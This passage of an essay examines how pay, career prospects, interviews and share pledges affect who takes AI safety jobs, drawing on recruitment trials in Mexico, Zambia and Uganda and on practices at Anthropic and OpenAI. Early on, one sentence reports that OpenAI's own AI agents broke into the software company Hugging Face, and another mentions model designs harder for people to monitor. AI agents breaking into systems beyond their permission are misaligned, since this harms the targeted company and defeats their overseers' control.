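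Employees have had some influence from inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits OpenAI employees with winning commitments from the company after they raised concerns about its political activities. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is harder to interpret. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had pushed for more cooperation on safety with other organisations and had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder for people to monitor, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. They dispute this and say the company never told them in writing what the information was. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports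 that two of them had worked on the investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at the software company Hugging Face.

Whichever account is right, the three had done some of what supporters of inside influence hope insiders will do. They say their dismissal has made former colleagues more cautious. Opponents of company jobs had predicted that an insider would get only one chance to raise the alarm, and that fear of wasting it would make people wait too long. These opponents also expected companies to reserve the most important information for senior staff, a group that newcomers would take years to join.

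80,000 Hours' guide to working at frontier AI companies now says "it's complicated" and recommends considering jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment, security and some governance work. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, communications and work on making models more powerful, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. It says the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a main reason to join, and it tells people to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit.

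A critic objects that this sort of advice has already done damage by encouraging the most ethically motivated people, who might have accepted an academic's salary, to join the companies, leaving universities with fewer independent experts to criticise the companies or advise governments. Some of the people whose views the guide passes on also have financial ties to the companies. The guide refers readers to an essay by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and discloses in a footnote that he co-founded the charity's largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

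Wealth can also make it easier to resign. Someone who has sold $3 million of shares can spend 3.5 percent of the money a year, or $105,000 before tax, and no longer needs a job. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. A former OpenAI researcher who now argues for more integrity in the field admitted that he does so with the money and prestige he gained there. He thought his younger self would have needed both money and a close view of how prestigious institutions fail before he could think independently of them.

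The financial freedom comes late, though. Anthropic's 2025 tender offer, for example, excluded staff with less than two years' service. During those first years, a new researcher with a mortgage and $5 million in unvested equity may have to decide whether to report a failed test, when she has a lot to lose and little money she can spend.

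## What field experiments show about pay and who applies

Heyes's model and the examples based on it depended on assumptions about what people could earn elsewhere and how much they cared. Economists have tested the question directly by advertising the same public-service job in different places, randomly assigning the terms offered in each, and comparing who applied.

The main trials, in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda, had mixed results. Higher pay did no visible harm in Mexico, and career prospects attracted better health workers in Zambia, but in Uganda the promise of good earnings discouraged some of the people who cared most from applying.

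### Salaries for public jobs in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting 350 community development agents for 167 poor municipalities with serious drug cartel problems. The agents would find out which public services people lacked and tell the federal government. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment that varied the salary across 106 recruitment sites, most of them towns with a small community college. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, at 65 sites and 3,750 at the other 41. Both were good wages locally, at about the 80th and 65th percentiles. Each town had only one salary, so that people wouldn't all apply wherever the pay was higher. Most applicants registered by phone, and the operator told them the salary for the place where they had seen the advertisement.

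The government then gave 2,254 people a three-hour exam. It included 12 visual puzzles that measure reasoning, a personality questionnaire and a standard scale of public service motivation, on which people rated their agreement with 40 statements about topics like compassion, civic duty and self-sacrifice.

The better-paid sites attracted about 23 applicants each and the others about 18, a difference of 26 percent that could have been due to chance. The applicants themselves differed more clearly. Those at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job, solved half a puzzle more on average, and were more conscientious and emotionally stable. The better-paid sites also drew an average of 5.9 applicants who had earned more than 5,500 pesos, compared with 2.9 at the others, although the job paid 5,000 at most. But only 14 percent of all applicants had a job when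 they applied, so few of them were giving up a better salary.

Applicants offered higher pay also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the motivation index, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. That difference would move a typical applicant from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Their scores on integrity tests were no different. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that they found no sign of higher pay attracting less motivated people, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

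The motivation scores come from applicants' descriptions of themselves. Nobody told applicants whether the questionnaire would affect their chances, and those applying for the 5,000-peso jobs had slightly more reason to sound compassionate than those applying for the 3,750-peso jobs. The researchers asked everyone to sign an honour code and found no pattern in the answers that suggested faking. They also included games about sharing money, but the money was hypothetical.

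The government offered the jobs at random to people who had passed a minimum score on the puzzles, so it did not try to pick the most motivated. Of those offered a job, 43 percent accepted at the lower salary and 58 percent at the higher one. The government also randomly assigned each candidate a municipality to work in. Every extra ten kilometres from home cut acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower salary but made almost no difference at the higher one. J-PAL notes that the study didn't track how well people did the job.

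Dal Bó and colleagues explain the result with a model much like Heyes's. If motivation is unrelated to what people could earn elsewhere, a higher salary lowers the average motivation of applicants, as Heyes predicted. But motivation and earning power may go together, in which case a higher salary raises the average of both among applicants, provided that earning power increases faster than motivation.

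To apply the model to safety jobs, suppose that everyone who might take the job is willing to give up as much as half of their outside offer, and that offers are spread evenly from $150,000 to $550,000. A salary of $200,000 attracts people with offers up to $400,000, who are willing to give up $137,500 on average. A salary of $250,000 attracts people with offers up to $500,000, who are willing to give up $162,500 on average. In this example, the lower salary keeps out the most committed people because they also have the highest outside offers.

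### Career prospects in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's Ministry of Health was creating a new civil service position, community health assistant, to replace informal health workers, many of whom were volunteers. The assistants would visit rural households, treat minor problems and refer people to clinics. The ministry's head of human resources worried about what would happen once they saw themselves as civil servants, and asked, "Will they be connected to the community?"

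*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this. The researchers divided the programme's 48 districts into two equal groups. Recruitment posters in one group emphasised promotion to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer, and the chance to work with medical experts. Posters in the other emphasised helping family and neighbours and being a respected local leader. Neither poster mentioned pay, which the ministry hadn't yet set.

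The ministry then trained all its recruits together for a year and told them the same things about promotion. Because their prospects in the job were identical, any later difference in their work should come from the kind of people each poster attracted. To check this, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career-poster districts put 38 percent more beans on career opportunities than the others did. When the researchers repeated the exercise 22 months later, the two groups' answers were much the same.

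The ministry interviewed 1,585 applicants. Those from the career-poster districts had higher average school exam scores (24.8 against 23.3), and more of them hoped for a more senior health job (25 percent against 19 percent). The researchers measured what they call prosociality, the wish to help other people, in two ways. They asked applicants whether they expected to be living in the community in five to ten years, and had them choose among pictures of circles labelled "self" and "community" that overlapped to different degrees.

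The average prosociality score was 2.34 in the career-poster districts and 2.51 in the others. If the posters made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers say that career prospects attracted less prosocial applicants, but the gap on this measure is weak evidence for that.

A panel of five people in each community chose two applicants. Having one of the three best exam results raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, and being one of the three most prosocial raised it by 3 to 7. Recruits from the career-poster districts had better exam results than the other recruits (27.2 against 25.6), and both groups had the same average prosociality score, 2.55. If the panels had drawn names at random, the average prosociality score would have been about 2.46 in the career-poster districts and 2.54 in the others.

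The researchers' explanation resembles the earlier example of an employer that hired the most able people who would accept. Someone with excellent exam results can usually find better-paid work than visiting remote households, so if she applies anyway, she probably cares about the community. Weaker applicants have fewer alternatives, and career prospects may attract some who care less, but the panels rarely hired them.

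Recruits from the career-poster districts made 94 more household visits over 18 months than the other recruits, who averaged 319. They also held twice as many community meetings. Visits declined in both groups, but the lead stayed at about 30 visits in each six-month period, so it grew from 20 percent in the first period to 51 percent in the last. That counts against the idea that ambitious people start well and then lose interest.

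The workers reported their own visits by text message, so the researchers checked the reports against clinic records and a household survey, and found that they matched reasonably well. They also measured results that the workers couldn't have invented. In areas served by the career-poster recruits, 30 percent more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight was 25 percent lower.

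The ambitious recruits didn't leave sooner, either. About 18 percent of recruits stopped making visits after their compulsory first year, whichever poster had attracted them. By 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for the training needed to move up.

Exam results, ambition and the other traits the researchers recorded explained less than half of the gap in visits. The career poster seems to have attracted people who were better in ways no test had picked up, so the ministry couldn't have got the same result by using the community poster and testing applicants more carefully.

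### Expected earnings in Uganda

BRAC, one of the world's largest non-governmental organisations, employs women part-time as community health promoters in Uganda. They visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They also sell goods such as soap, painkillers and salt at a small profit. Earnings vary a lot, and the job was new to the women BRAC offered it to in 2012.

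In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the earnings mentioned in BRAC's leaflets and kept the rest of the job description the same. Depending on the leaflet, women read that they could earn up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59), up to 30,000 (about $9) or at least 7,000 (about $2). Deserranno ran two experiments with 315 newly formed, all-female microfinance groups. In one, 6,845 women read a leaflet and answered questions about the job. In the other, 4,863 women could apply for it.

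Promising higher earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants. But J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the leaflet mentioned high earnings, while women who had never volunteered were more likely to. In the separate experiment on perceptions, 40 percent of the comparison group thought the job put making money ahead of social goals such as better community health, compared with 47 percent of women who read the highest earnings figure.

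Heyes's model doesn't predict this, because a higher wage in the model never puts off anyone with a vocation. In Uganda, the pay changed what women believed the job was, and some who wanted to help their community decided it wasn't for them.

In the example of 500 candidates, 37.5 mission-minded people and 50 others accept at $200,000. Suppose the employer raises the salary to $250,000, and mission-minded candidates take this as a sign that the job is mostly product work. The job is then worth only $40,000 to them on top of the wage, instead of $100,000. They accept if their outside offer is below $290,000, so 35 of them do, along with 100 others. The raise has slightly reduced the number of mission-minded people who accept and doubled the number of others, whom the employer didn't particularly want. If the salary hadn't changed their view of the job, 50 mission-minded people would have accepted.

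The women BRAC recruited with the highest pay figure also did worse in the job. They carried out fewer checks before and after births than those recruited with the lowest figure, and were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. J-PAL reports that their dropout rate was 72 percent higher, which implies that about a third of them quit, compared with about a fifth of those recruited with the lowest figure.

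Deserranno attributes this to the loss of the most socially motivated women, who stayed longer and worked better. Disappointment may also have played a part. Ashraf and colleagues cite her study for the finding that promoters who earned less than they expected were more likely to drop out. A woman who had hoped for $59 a month and earned $9 might well leave, even if she cared about her neighbours' health. Both explanations could be true, but only the first is about the kind of person high pay attracts.

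BRAC changed its recruitment afterwards. It now stresses that the role is voluntary and says less about the money.

### Bonuses in Rwanda and the choice of workers in Sierra Leone

The Zambian researchers compared recruits who had come for different reasons but then worked on the same terms. A trial among Rwandan primary school teachers varied the terms as well. In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some local job markets to advertise a fixed wage and others to advertise pay that depended on pupils' performance. After the teachers were hired, the researchers unexpectedly assigned the contracts again, this time school by school, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage got performance pay and vice versa.

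Comparing teachers who had applied for the same contract but now worked under different ones shows how the bonus affected effort. Comparing teachers who had applied for different contracts but now worked under the same one shows whom each contract attracted. By the second year, the effect on effort had raised pupil learning by 0.16 standard deviations. Including the effect of who applied brought the total to 0.20, so the teachers who applied for performance pay seem to have been slightly better, if anything. The trial varied how pay depended on results, not how much the job paid.

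In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues compared two ways of choosing community animal health workers in about 360 villages in Sierra Leone. In some villages a public meeting chose the worker, and in others the authorities and the local paramount chief chose together. The researchers also randomly assigned some workers to public performance reviews and some to bonuses.

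Bonuses improved performance by about 0.06 and public reviews by about 0.05, on an index where workers with neither averaged about 0.50. Who had chosen the worker made almost no difference, with an estimated effect of 0.01. However, the village and the chief put forward different people in only 100 villages. The estimate for those villages alone is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as that of the bonuses.

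### Why the results differ

| Country | What varied | Who applied | How the recruits did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Salary of about $375 or $500 a month | Abler people, at least as motivated by their own account | Not studied |
| Zambia | Posters stressing career or community | Abler people, perhaps less prosocial on average | More visits, healthier children |
| Uganda | Expected earnings of about $2 to $59 a month | More people, but fewer past volunteers | Fewer health checks, more resignations |
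| Rwanda | Fixed wage or pay for pupils' results | Teachers who were slightly more effective, if anything | Pupils learned more, mostly because of effort |

The results differ partly because applicants knew different amounts about the jobs. In Mexico the job was a full-time government post, and most people heard the salary from an operator after they had read about the work and decided to call. In Zambia the posters said openly what the job offered. The Ugandan women were reading about an unfamiliar job that mixed health care with selling soap. Their leaflets differed only in the earnings figure, which was a good clue to whether the health care or the selling mattered more.

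The size of the pay difference matters too. A job that pays 5,000 pesos instead of 3,750 looks like a somewhat better version of the same job. The highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was nearly 29 times the lowest, so a reader could easily mistake a job that might pay $59 a month for a different kind of job from one that pays at least $2.

How the employer chooses staff also matters. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each post and picked the strongest, which removed any small difference in prosociality the posters had caused. In Uganda, a single BRAC officer interviewed only two or three applicants for each vacancy. If the extra applicants drawn by Zambia's career poster had come to her instead, she would have had less chance to turn away the least prosocial.

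The Zambian panels also had an advantage that few employers share, because they were probably judging people they had known for years. Three of the five members came from the neighbourhood health committee, whose endorsement applicants needed before they could apply. The Sierra Leone trial gives some reason to doubt that knowing the applicants helps, since villagers there didn't choose noticeably better workers than the chiefs and officials did, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

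Career prospects may also attract different people than cash does. A promise of promotion is worth most to people who expect to earn it, while an extra $50 a month is worth the same to a lazy applicant as to a hard-working one. Ashraf and colleagues add that a senior job lets someone help more patients or influence important decisions, so the prospect of promotion can appeal to people because they care about others. The earnings advertised on BRAC's leaflets did not offer these opportunities.

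The trials measured motivation differently, and this alone could account for some of the disagreement. The Mexican applicants only had to agree or disagree with statements about compassion, while the Ugandan result depends on whether women had already given up their time to volunteer.

### Applying the trials to AI companies

Safety employers would struggle to test how pay affects who applies by advertising one job at two salaries, because they advertise online to a small international field whose members would soon compare the two advertisements. The Mexican researchers could run such a test because people in one town were unlikely to hear what another town was offering. Evidence for AI safety therefore has to come from the existing trials, and its value depends on how similar the jobs in those trials are to safety work.

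Pay at frontier AI companies is far outside the range anyone has tested. The Mexican trial raised a good local wage by a third, while Anthropic's London salaries are nearly three times the AI Security Institute's.

The Zambian explanation also depends on able people giving something up to take the job. The American Economic Association's *Finding the best person for the job* (2020), based on an interview with the researchers, stresses that the health post was a good job but no better than typical private-sector ones. A job at Anthropic fits that description for an engineer with an offer from Meta, but not for a graduate whose best alternative is the Alan Turing Institute.

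The trials are a better guide for charities and public institutes than for frontier companies. If the Turing Institute raised its £45,000 salary by a third, as in the Mexican trial, it would pay £60,000. An engineer who could earn £250,000 at Anthropic would still be giving up £190,000 a year. The institute would probably attract abler applicants, and the sacrifice would still make their commitment believable. People who want safety charities to pay more can cite the Mexican and Zambian results with some confidence, but those results are little help in judging whether Anthropic's alignment team would be any less committed at $500,000 than at $350,000.

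None of these trials included equity. Equity is a little like the Ugandan earnings, where the chance of a large sum attracted people and many got much less. Someone who joined Anthropic in late 2026 expecting the share price to keep rising may be disappointed in the same way, although unvested shares would give her a reason to stay that BRAC's promoters didn't have. Equity is also a little like a career ladder, because the reward comes years later.

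The Zambian researchers removed the difference between their two groups once people had joined, so that they could study selection alone. An AI company can't do that, because a researcher attracted by equity will still own it while she is judging the company's models. The trial didn't test how owning it would affect her. Because the ministry told all its recruits about promotion, the results also can't show whether working towards promotion made any of them better or worse at the job.

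The quality of the work was also much easier to see in these trials than it often is in AI safety. Supervisors can check whether a health worker visited a household, and a nurse can weigh a child. Ambitious people may do especially well at this kind of work because supervisors can see their effort and reward it. For safety work that is just as easy to check, the Zambian results are a fair reason to hire the most capable engineer and not worry much about why she applied.

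The Zambian results are much less reassuring about jobs that involve deciding which dangers to test for. The closest equivalent in Zambia would be a health worker noticing that something unusual is making children ill in a village nobody asked her to visit. The researchers measured visits, clinic attendance and children's weight, which might not have shown whether career-minded recruits were worse at noticing such things. The better child health in those recruits' areas is some reassurance, because they would have had trouble achieving it while neglecting everything that wasn't measured.

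Applicants know much more about the large AI companies than the Ugandan women knew about the health promoter's job. Someone applying to OpenAI has probably used its products and may have read former employees' complaints about it. She would hardly change her mind about the company's purpose if it advertised a safety job at $450,000 instead of $400,000. Unusually high pay is therefore more likely to put off mission-minded people when a new safety charity offers it, because they would have little else to judge the charity's purpose by.

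Outsiders often can't tell what a particular team does. BRAC's job combined health care with sales, and OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team combines safety with making better models. Candidates who are unsure which part is more important may look for clues, but salary is a poor one because AI companies seem to pay similar amounts for both kinds of work. The wording of the advertisement probably matters more than the salary. BRAC found it worthwhile to talk less about money and more about service, and the AI Security Institute's job posting does the same.

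In the health trials, almost everyone would agree that the work was worth doing. People who wanted to help others also wanted to do the job well, so a researcher could use one motive to measure the other. At a frontier AI company, someone can have one motive without the other, because people who care a great deal about the dangers of AI disagree about whether the company makes those dangers worse. Holly Elmore, who wouldn't apply at any salary, would score high on a questionnaire about compassion and civic duty. So would someone who thinks that building AGI quickly will cure diseases, and someone who joined because she thinks the company is moving much too fast.

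Some of the most committed people are therefore missing from the companies' applicants for reasons unrelated to pay. Raising salaries might bring in a few who had mild objections. The Mexican candidates minded working far from home when the job paid 3,750 pesos but hardly minded it at 5,000. Similarly, a researcher with doubts about Anthropic might turn down $150,000 and accept $500,000. Once hired, she might be one of the more careful people on her team, or she might stop thinking about her doubts. The Mexican result doesn't help predict which, because working far from home is only an inconvenience, while her doubts are about whether the job should exist.

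## Whether lower pay, interviews or pledges reveal commitment

An employer that pays $400,000 will attract applicants who would have accepted half as much and applicants who wouldn't, and all of them can claim to care about AI risk. A sign of commitment helps distinguish them only if a pretender would lose more by giving it than he would gain from the job. Accepting $100,000 a year less is an expensive way to fake commitment, so many people have treated it as the best test available.

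### Taking a lower salary

The example of 500 candidates assumes that only mission-minded people would turn down a better offer to take the $200,000 job. Suppose that 40 of the 400 others would also give up as much as $100,000 a year for the freedom to choose their own research. Among candidates with outside offers between $200,000 and $300,000, 25 mission-minded people and 10 of those 40 would accept the job. An employer who took the pay cut as proof of commitment would be wrong in 10 of 35 cases.

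Researchers do seem to accept lower pay for more freedom. One economist compared the job offers each postdoctoral biologist had received and found that those with more room for science tended to pay less, even among jobs outside universities. Comparing pay across different biologists would be misleading, because firms that let their staff do science may also hire better researchers and pay them more. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, cites a finding that better-qualified scientists will give up more pay to be allowed to publish. An engineer who leaves a company for the AI Security Institute may also want more freedom in research.

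Burbano tested whether people also accept less from an employer that does good. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, she posed as a company hiring people to interpret an image, which took about a minute. Some of the 434 workers first read about the company's gifts to charity. Each worker then marked which payments between nothing and 30 cents they would accept. Burbano drew the payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had agreed to that amount, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Workers who had read about the gifts wanted 14.0 cents on average and the rest wanted 15.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the effect came from workers with perfect ratings, who wanted about 7 cents more than other workers if they hadn't read about the gifts. Those who had read about them gave up about 6 of those 7 cents.

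Her other experiment was on Elance, a freelancing site, where a real start-up wanted someone to copy data into a spreadsheet. Of the 79 people who bid, those who had read that the company hoped to benefit the community and the environment asked for $73 on average, 44 percent less than the $131 the others requested. A few very high bids account for some of the gap, which was about $33 after Burbano adjusted for differences between the bidders and left out the top and bottom 2 percent of bids.

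Her follow-up questions on Mechanical Turk suggest that the message worked because many workers took the gifts as a sign that the company would treat them fairly and pay what it had promised. Workers who saw the gifts this way wanted nearly 4 cents less than those who didn't. Even a completely selfish worker would prefer a fair employer, so careerists might also accept lower pay from an AI company with a reputation for being responsible.

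In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) looked for the same discount in pay records from Sweden's private sector from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability, and compared pay in the top fifth with pay elsewhere. They mainly studied men, because military enlistment tests had measured the men's ability. Workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8 percent less than similar people in the same occupation elsewhere. The gap was about 13 percent in occupations that exist in nearly every industry, and about 5 percent for people who moved between the two kinds of industry. Within a single industry, the firms with the best environmental ratings paid about 4 percent less.

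The workers didn't have shorter hours, and the pay gap was still there after ten years in the job, so it probably isn't because these jobs are more comfortable or lead somewhere better. The ratings are a weaker part of the evidence, because the raters were mostly in their twenties, came from many countries and gave their opinions in 2021, up to 20 years after the Swedes had chosen their jobs.

The market gap is also poor evidence of how much pay the keenest workers would give up. A firm that needs many staff has to pay what the least keen of them will accept, so the others would probably have accepted less. Even so, 8 percent of a $400,000 salary is only $32,000. An engineer who takes £95,000 at the AI Security Institute when they could earn £250,000 at Anthropic in London gives up 62 percent, which an ordinary liking for decent employers wouldn't explain.

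Some people who took large pay cuts to work in effective altruism are wary of claiming credit for them. One said that doing work that matched their values improved their life so much that a large cut was worth it for selfish reasons. Many people also accept low pay in government and universities, sometimes for work they believe in less.

An employer may also struggle to tell whether someone gave up higher pay, because it knows the salary they accepted but often not the one they refused. In the argument over charity pay, one critic mentioned a charity advertising an operations job at £58,400 for someone with a year's experience. The critic's friend, who had two or three years of project management experience at a London law firm, earned £40,000 to £50,000. The critic also knew a fair number of young people in Britain who could get about their best pay from a charity job in the movement. Others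 replied that most candidates, especially the ones worth hiring, could earn more elsewhere.

A short pay cut may be an investment. Two years at $100,000 below the market rate costs $200,000, and if the experience leads to a job that pays $200,000 a year more than the person would otherwise have earned, they recover that in one year. Enough people now move from safety charities to frontier AI companies, or hope to, that a careerist could reasonably start at a charity.

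A company that already pays well can't easily use this test, except by asking what applicants gave up in the past. It can't learn much about commitment from its total wage bill either. Mission-minded staff should accept less pay, but people who care about safety are scarcer and may work harder, and both would push their pay up. So Anthropic's staff could be more committed than OpenAI's even if Anthropic doesn't pay less for the same work.

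### What a smaller risk is worth

A calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates how much pay a researcher should be willing to give up to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. A value of $6.5 million means that a typical person would pay $6,500 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying.

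Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her work will cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. On average it cuts the risk by 0.25 points. If her life is valued at $6.5 million, that reduction is worth $16,250 to her, or $81,250 if she values her own safety five times as highly as most people do. The calculation compared this with the $440,000 in pay she would give up by spending five years as a graduate student on $35,000 instead of as a software engineer on $123,000. On these numbers, fear for her own life wouldn't justify the lower-paid path.

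The reduction is worth more to her if she also cares about other people. If she values 150 friends and relatives at a tenth of her own life each, their safety adds $243,750. If she values all 8 billion people as highly as herself, at $20 million each, the reduction is worth $400 trillion.

The assumed effect of one researcher is very generous. The calculation put the whole risk at 20 percent, so 80 such researchers would remove it entirely. If the effect is a hundred times smaller, her own safety is worth about $160 and that of her 150 friends about $2,400, while the figure for all of humanity is still $4 trillion. Someone who takes a big pay cut to reduce the risk must therefore care a good deal about strangers, or have a very high opinion of their own research. (They may also simply not have done the sum.)

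None of this applies neatly to a frontier AI company, where the safety job is often the best-paid one on offer.

### Altruism and care about results

A psychologist objected to using low salaries to find committed staff because even a real sacrifice may show only that someone is generous. He had worked on surveys of the general public that measured willingness to give up resources for others, including distant strangers, and preference for the most effective way of helping. The two traits had a correlation of only about 0.24. If both follow a bell curve, about 58% of people in the more generous half would also be in the half that cares more about effectiveness, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

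Another researcher thought this result was weak evidence. A correlation of 0.24 is fairly large by the standards of personality psychology. The questions had also been chosen partly because they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have overstated or understated how closely the two traits are related. A different measure of concern for strangers correlated at 0.39 with the effectiveness scale, and using that figure would raise the 58 to about 63.

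At either figure, willingness to take a pay cut is a poor guide to whether someone has the qualities safety research needs. A researcher who accepts less money may still continue a project that isn't working because she likes it. The psychologist thought that people who fool themselves about the value of their work are a bigger problem than people who lie to get funding, and he doubted that willingness to take low pay had much to do with self-deception. He preferred to test for it directly, for instance by checking how well an applicant resists convenient conclusions, though he admitted this was hard.

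The defender of moderate salaries partly accepted this, since he had been treating willingness to work for less as equivalent to sharing the movement's values. But he doubted that many people would want a modestly paid job in something as odd as AI safety when they could earn the same working on climate change. The psychologist answered that quite a few applicants understood the movement only shallowly, and that a modest salary didn't put them off because they would otherwise have worked for ordinary charities.

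Someone else pointed out that direct tests become easier to fake as more is written about a movement, because people can learn how its members talk. A pay cut is then useful as separate evidence, even if it measures only one of the traits.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic pays too much to rely on financial sacrifice as a test of commitment, but it interviews every candidate about culture. Co-founder Daniela Amodei has said it has done so "since day one". Most of what is known about the questions comes from anonymous sources. One applicant told Axios they remembered being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company gives interviewers suggested questions rather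 than a full script. Colleagues nominate the interviewers, who also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary and how they dealt with it.

The press linked the question to Dario Amodei's reported worry about new hires, but it may predate that worry. Two former employees told Axios that interviews hadn't always included it, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that interviewers were already asking it in 2025.

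An anonymous writer on Blind described telling an interviewer that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", though the writer may have misread the reaction. The account still shows a problem with asking candidates how they would feel if their stock became worthless. Almost anyone would be unhappy to lose several million dollars. A candidate with a mortgage who admits this is being honest and might still support the decision that caused the loss, while someone pretending to be committed will claim to be at peace with it.

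A candidate gives up nothing by answering the culture interview's question about the share price, since he has no shares yet. He can also prepare for it, because Anthropic's careers page mentions the mission six times in its overview of the process, and the question has been in the news since August 2026. Some candidates pay for private coaching or practice interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Fore gives a price of more than $4,000, and the founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that this makes sense if "your salary goes up by $200,000". With those figures, coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises a candidate's chance of getting the job by more than 2 percentage points. The reports don't mention coaching for the culture interview, and most of the practice is probably technical, but a candidate willing to spend $4,000 on preparation can also prepare an answer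 about the share price on his own.

How much an interview helps depends on how much mission-minded people and others differ in their chances of passing. In the earlier example, 87.5 mission-minded people and 250 others would accept a job at $400,000.

| Mission-minded who pass | Others who pass | Mission-minded share of those left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no interview) | 100% | 26% |
| 90% | 30% | 51% |
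| 90% | 60% | 34% |
| 60% | 80% | 21% |

An interview that rejected 70 percent of the applicants who are not mission-minded would raise the mission-minded share more than cutting the salary to $200,000, which raised it to 43 percent. If preparation let those applicants pass twice as often, most of the gain from the interview would disappear. The last row shows what might happen if interviewers marked down honest answers, in which case the company would do better to skip the interview.

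The question about a moral quandary is probably more useful. An applicant can invent a story, but a good interviewer can ask who else was involved and what the applicant gave up, and a former manager may remember it differently. Someone who once annoyed a boss by delaying a faulty product has already made a sacrifice that is evidence of commitment. Interviewers may still reward loyalty to Anthropic instead of concern about AI. The most useful employee in a crisis may be the one who tells the chief executive he is wrong, and that person might not seem like a good cultural fit.

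Even an interviewer who judged a candidate perfectly couldn't tell how owning equity would later affect her.

Anthropic may learn more about a candidate's commitment by refusing to negotiate offers than by interviewing him. If the company matched every rival offer, it would learn nothing from an acceptance. Because it doesn't, a researcher who joins for $400,000 after refusing $600,000 elsewhere has made a real financial sacrifice, unless he expected Anthropic's shares to do better, which until late 2026 was a good bet. But the company learns this only after choosing him, and it learns nothing this way about the many candidates who had no better offer.

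### Giving shares away

Employees can also show that they care about more than money by giving some of it away. When an Anthropic employee donates vested shares to charity, the company may add its own gift under its donation matching plan. According to Protos, a news site that examined the prospectus, the company gives one non-voting share for each share donated by staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match employees' August donations, and paid it in October with about 28 million shares.

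If every match was one for one, staff gave about 28 million shares themselves, or 1 percent of the 2.8 billion covered by their options and RSUs. Much of that 2.8 billion hadn't vested, so they couldn't have donated it. Early employees, who have the most to give, may also have different matching terms. The company hasn't published how many people donated, and a few very rich employees could have given most of the shares.

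An employee who doesn't care about the charity gains nothing from the match, so she still loses the full value of each share she donates, less any tax relief. Donating is therefore good evidence of generosity, though matching weakens it a little. Without a match, someone will give up a dollar only if she values a dollar for the charity at least as much as a dollar for herself. A one-for-one match halves that threshold.

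A pledge to donate shares is much weaker evidence of commitment to safety than of generosity. The terms Protos quotes don't mention what the charity must do, and a donor can give to a children's hospital without ever thinking about AI. The pledge also comes too late to help with hiring, because new recruits have no vested shares to give.

Donating shares might change how someone behaves later, since an employee who has given away half of her vested shares loses less when the price falls. But employees can't donate unvested shares, so Leila, who has $5 million unvested, would still have as much to lose by being fired as a colleague with the same unvested shares who never donated. And if she donates to an AI safety charity that keeps the shares, the charity will also have a stake in Anthropic's success.

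### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have promised much more. A Barron's article in Mint, citing the prospectus, reports that they have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80 percent of their shares. Dario Amodei's stated reason is that he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thinks wealthy people have an obligation to help prevent it. Preventing inequality is a serious motive, but it is different from wanting AI to be safe.

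The pledges would be a smaller sacrifice for the founders than for people with less money. In August 2026 Fore put Amodei's net worth at $15.5 billion, and giving away 80 percent of that would leave him $3.1 billion. An engineer with $5 million who made the same promise would be left with $1 million, which might not buy her a house in San Francisco. Each founder also planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, which would have brought in $250 million at the $74 price the company had assumed and $280 million at the actual price of $83.

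The founders wouldn't lose control of the company either. They jointly own one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary issue. Each founder keeps a say in that share until he or she has sold or given away 98 percent of the stock held at the listing, so a founder who gave away 80 percent would have as much say as before over whether to delay a model.

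Since the pledges aren't binding, breaking one would damage only the person's reputation. That is a real harm for people as well known as the Amodeis, because journalists will keep asking about their pledges. It would be much smaller for an ordinary employee whose pledge only a few friends knew about.

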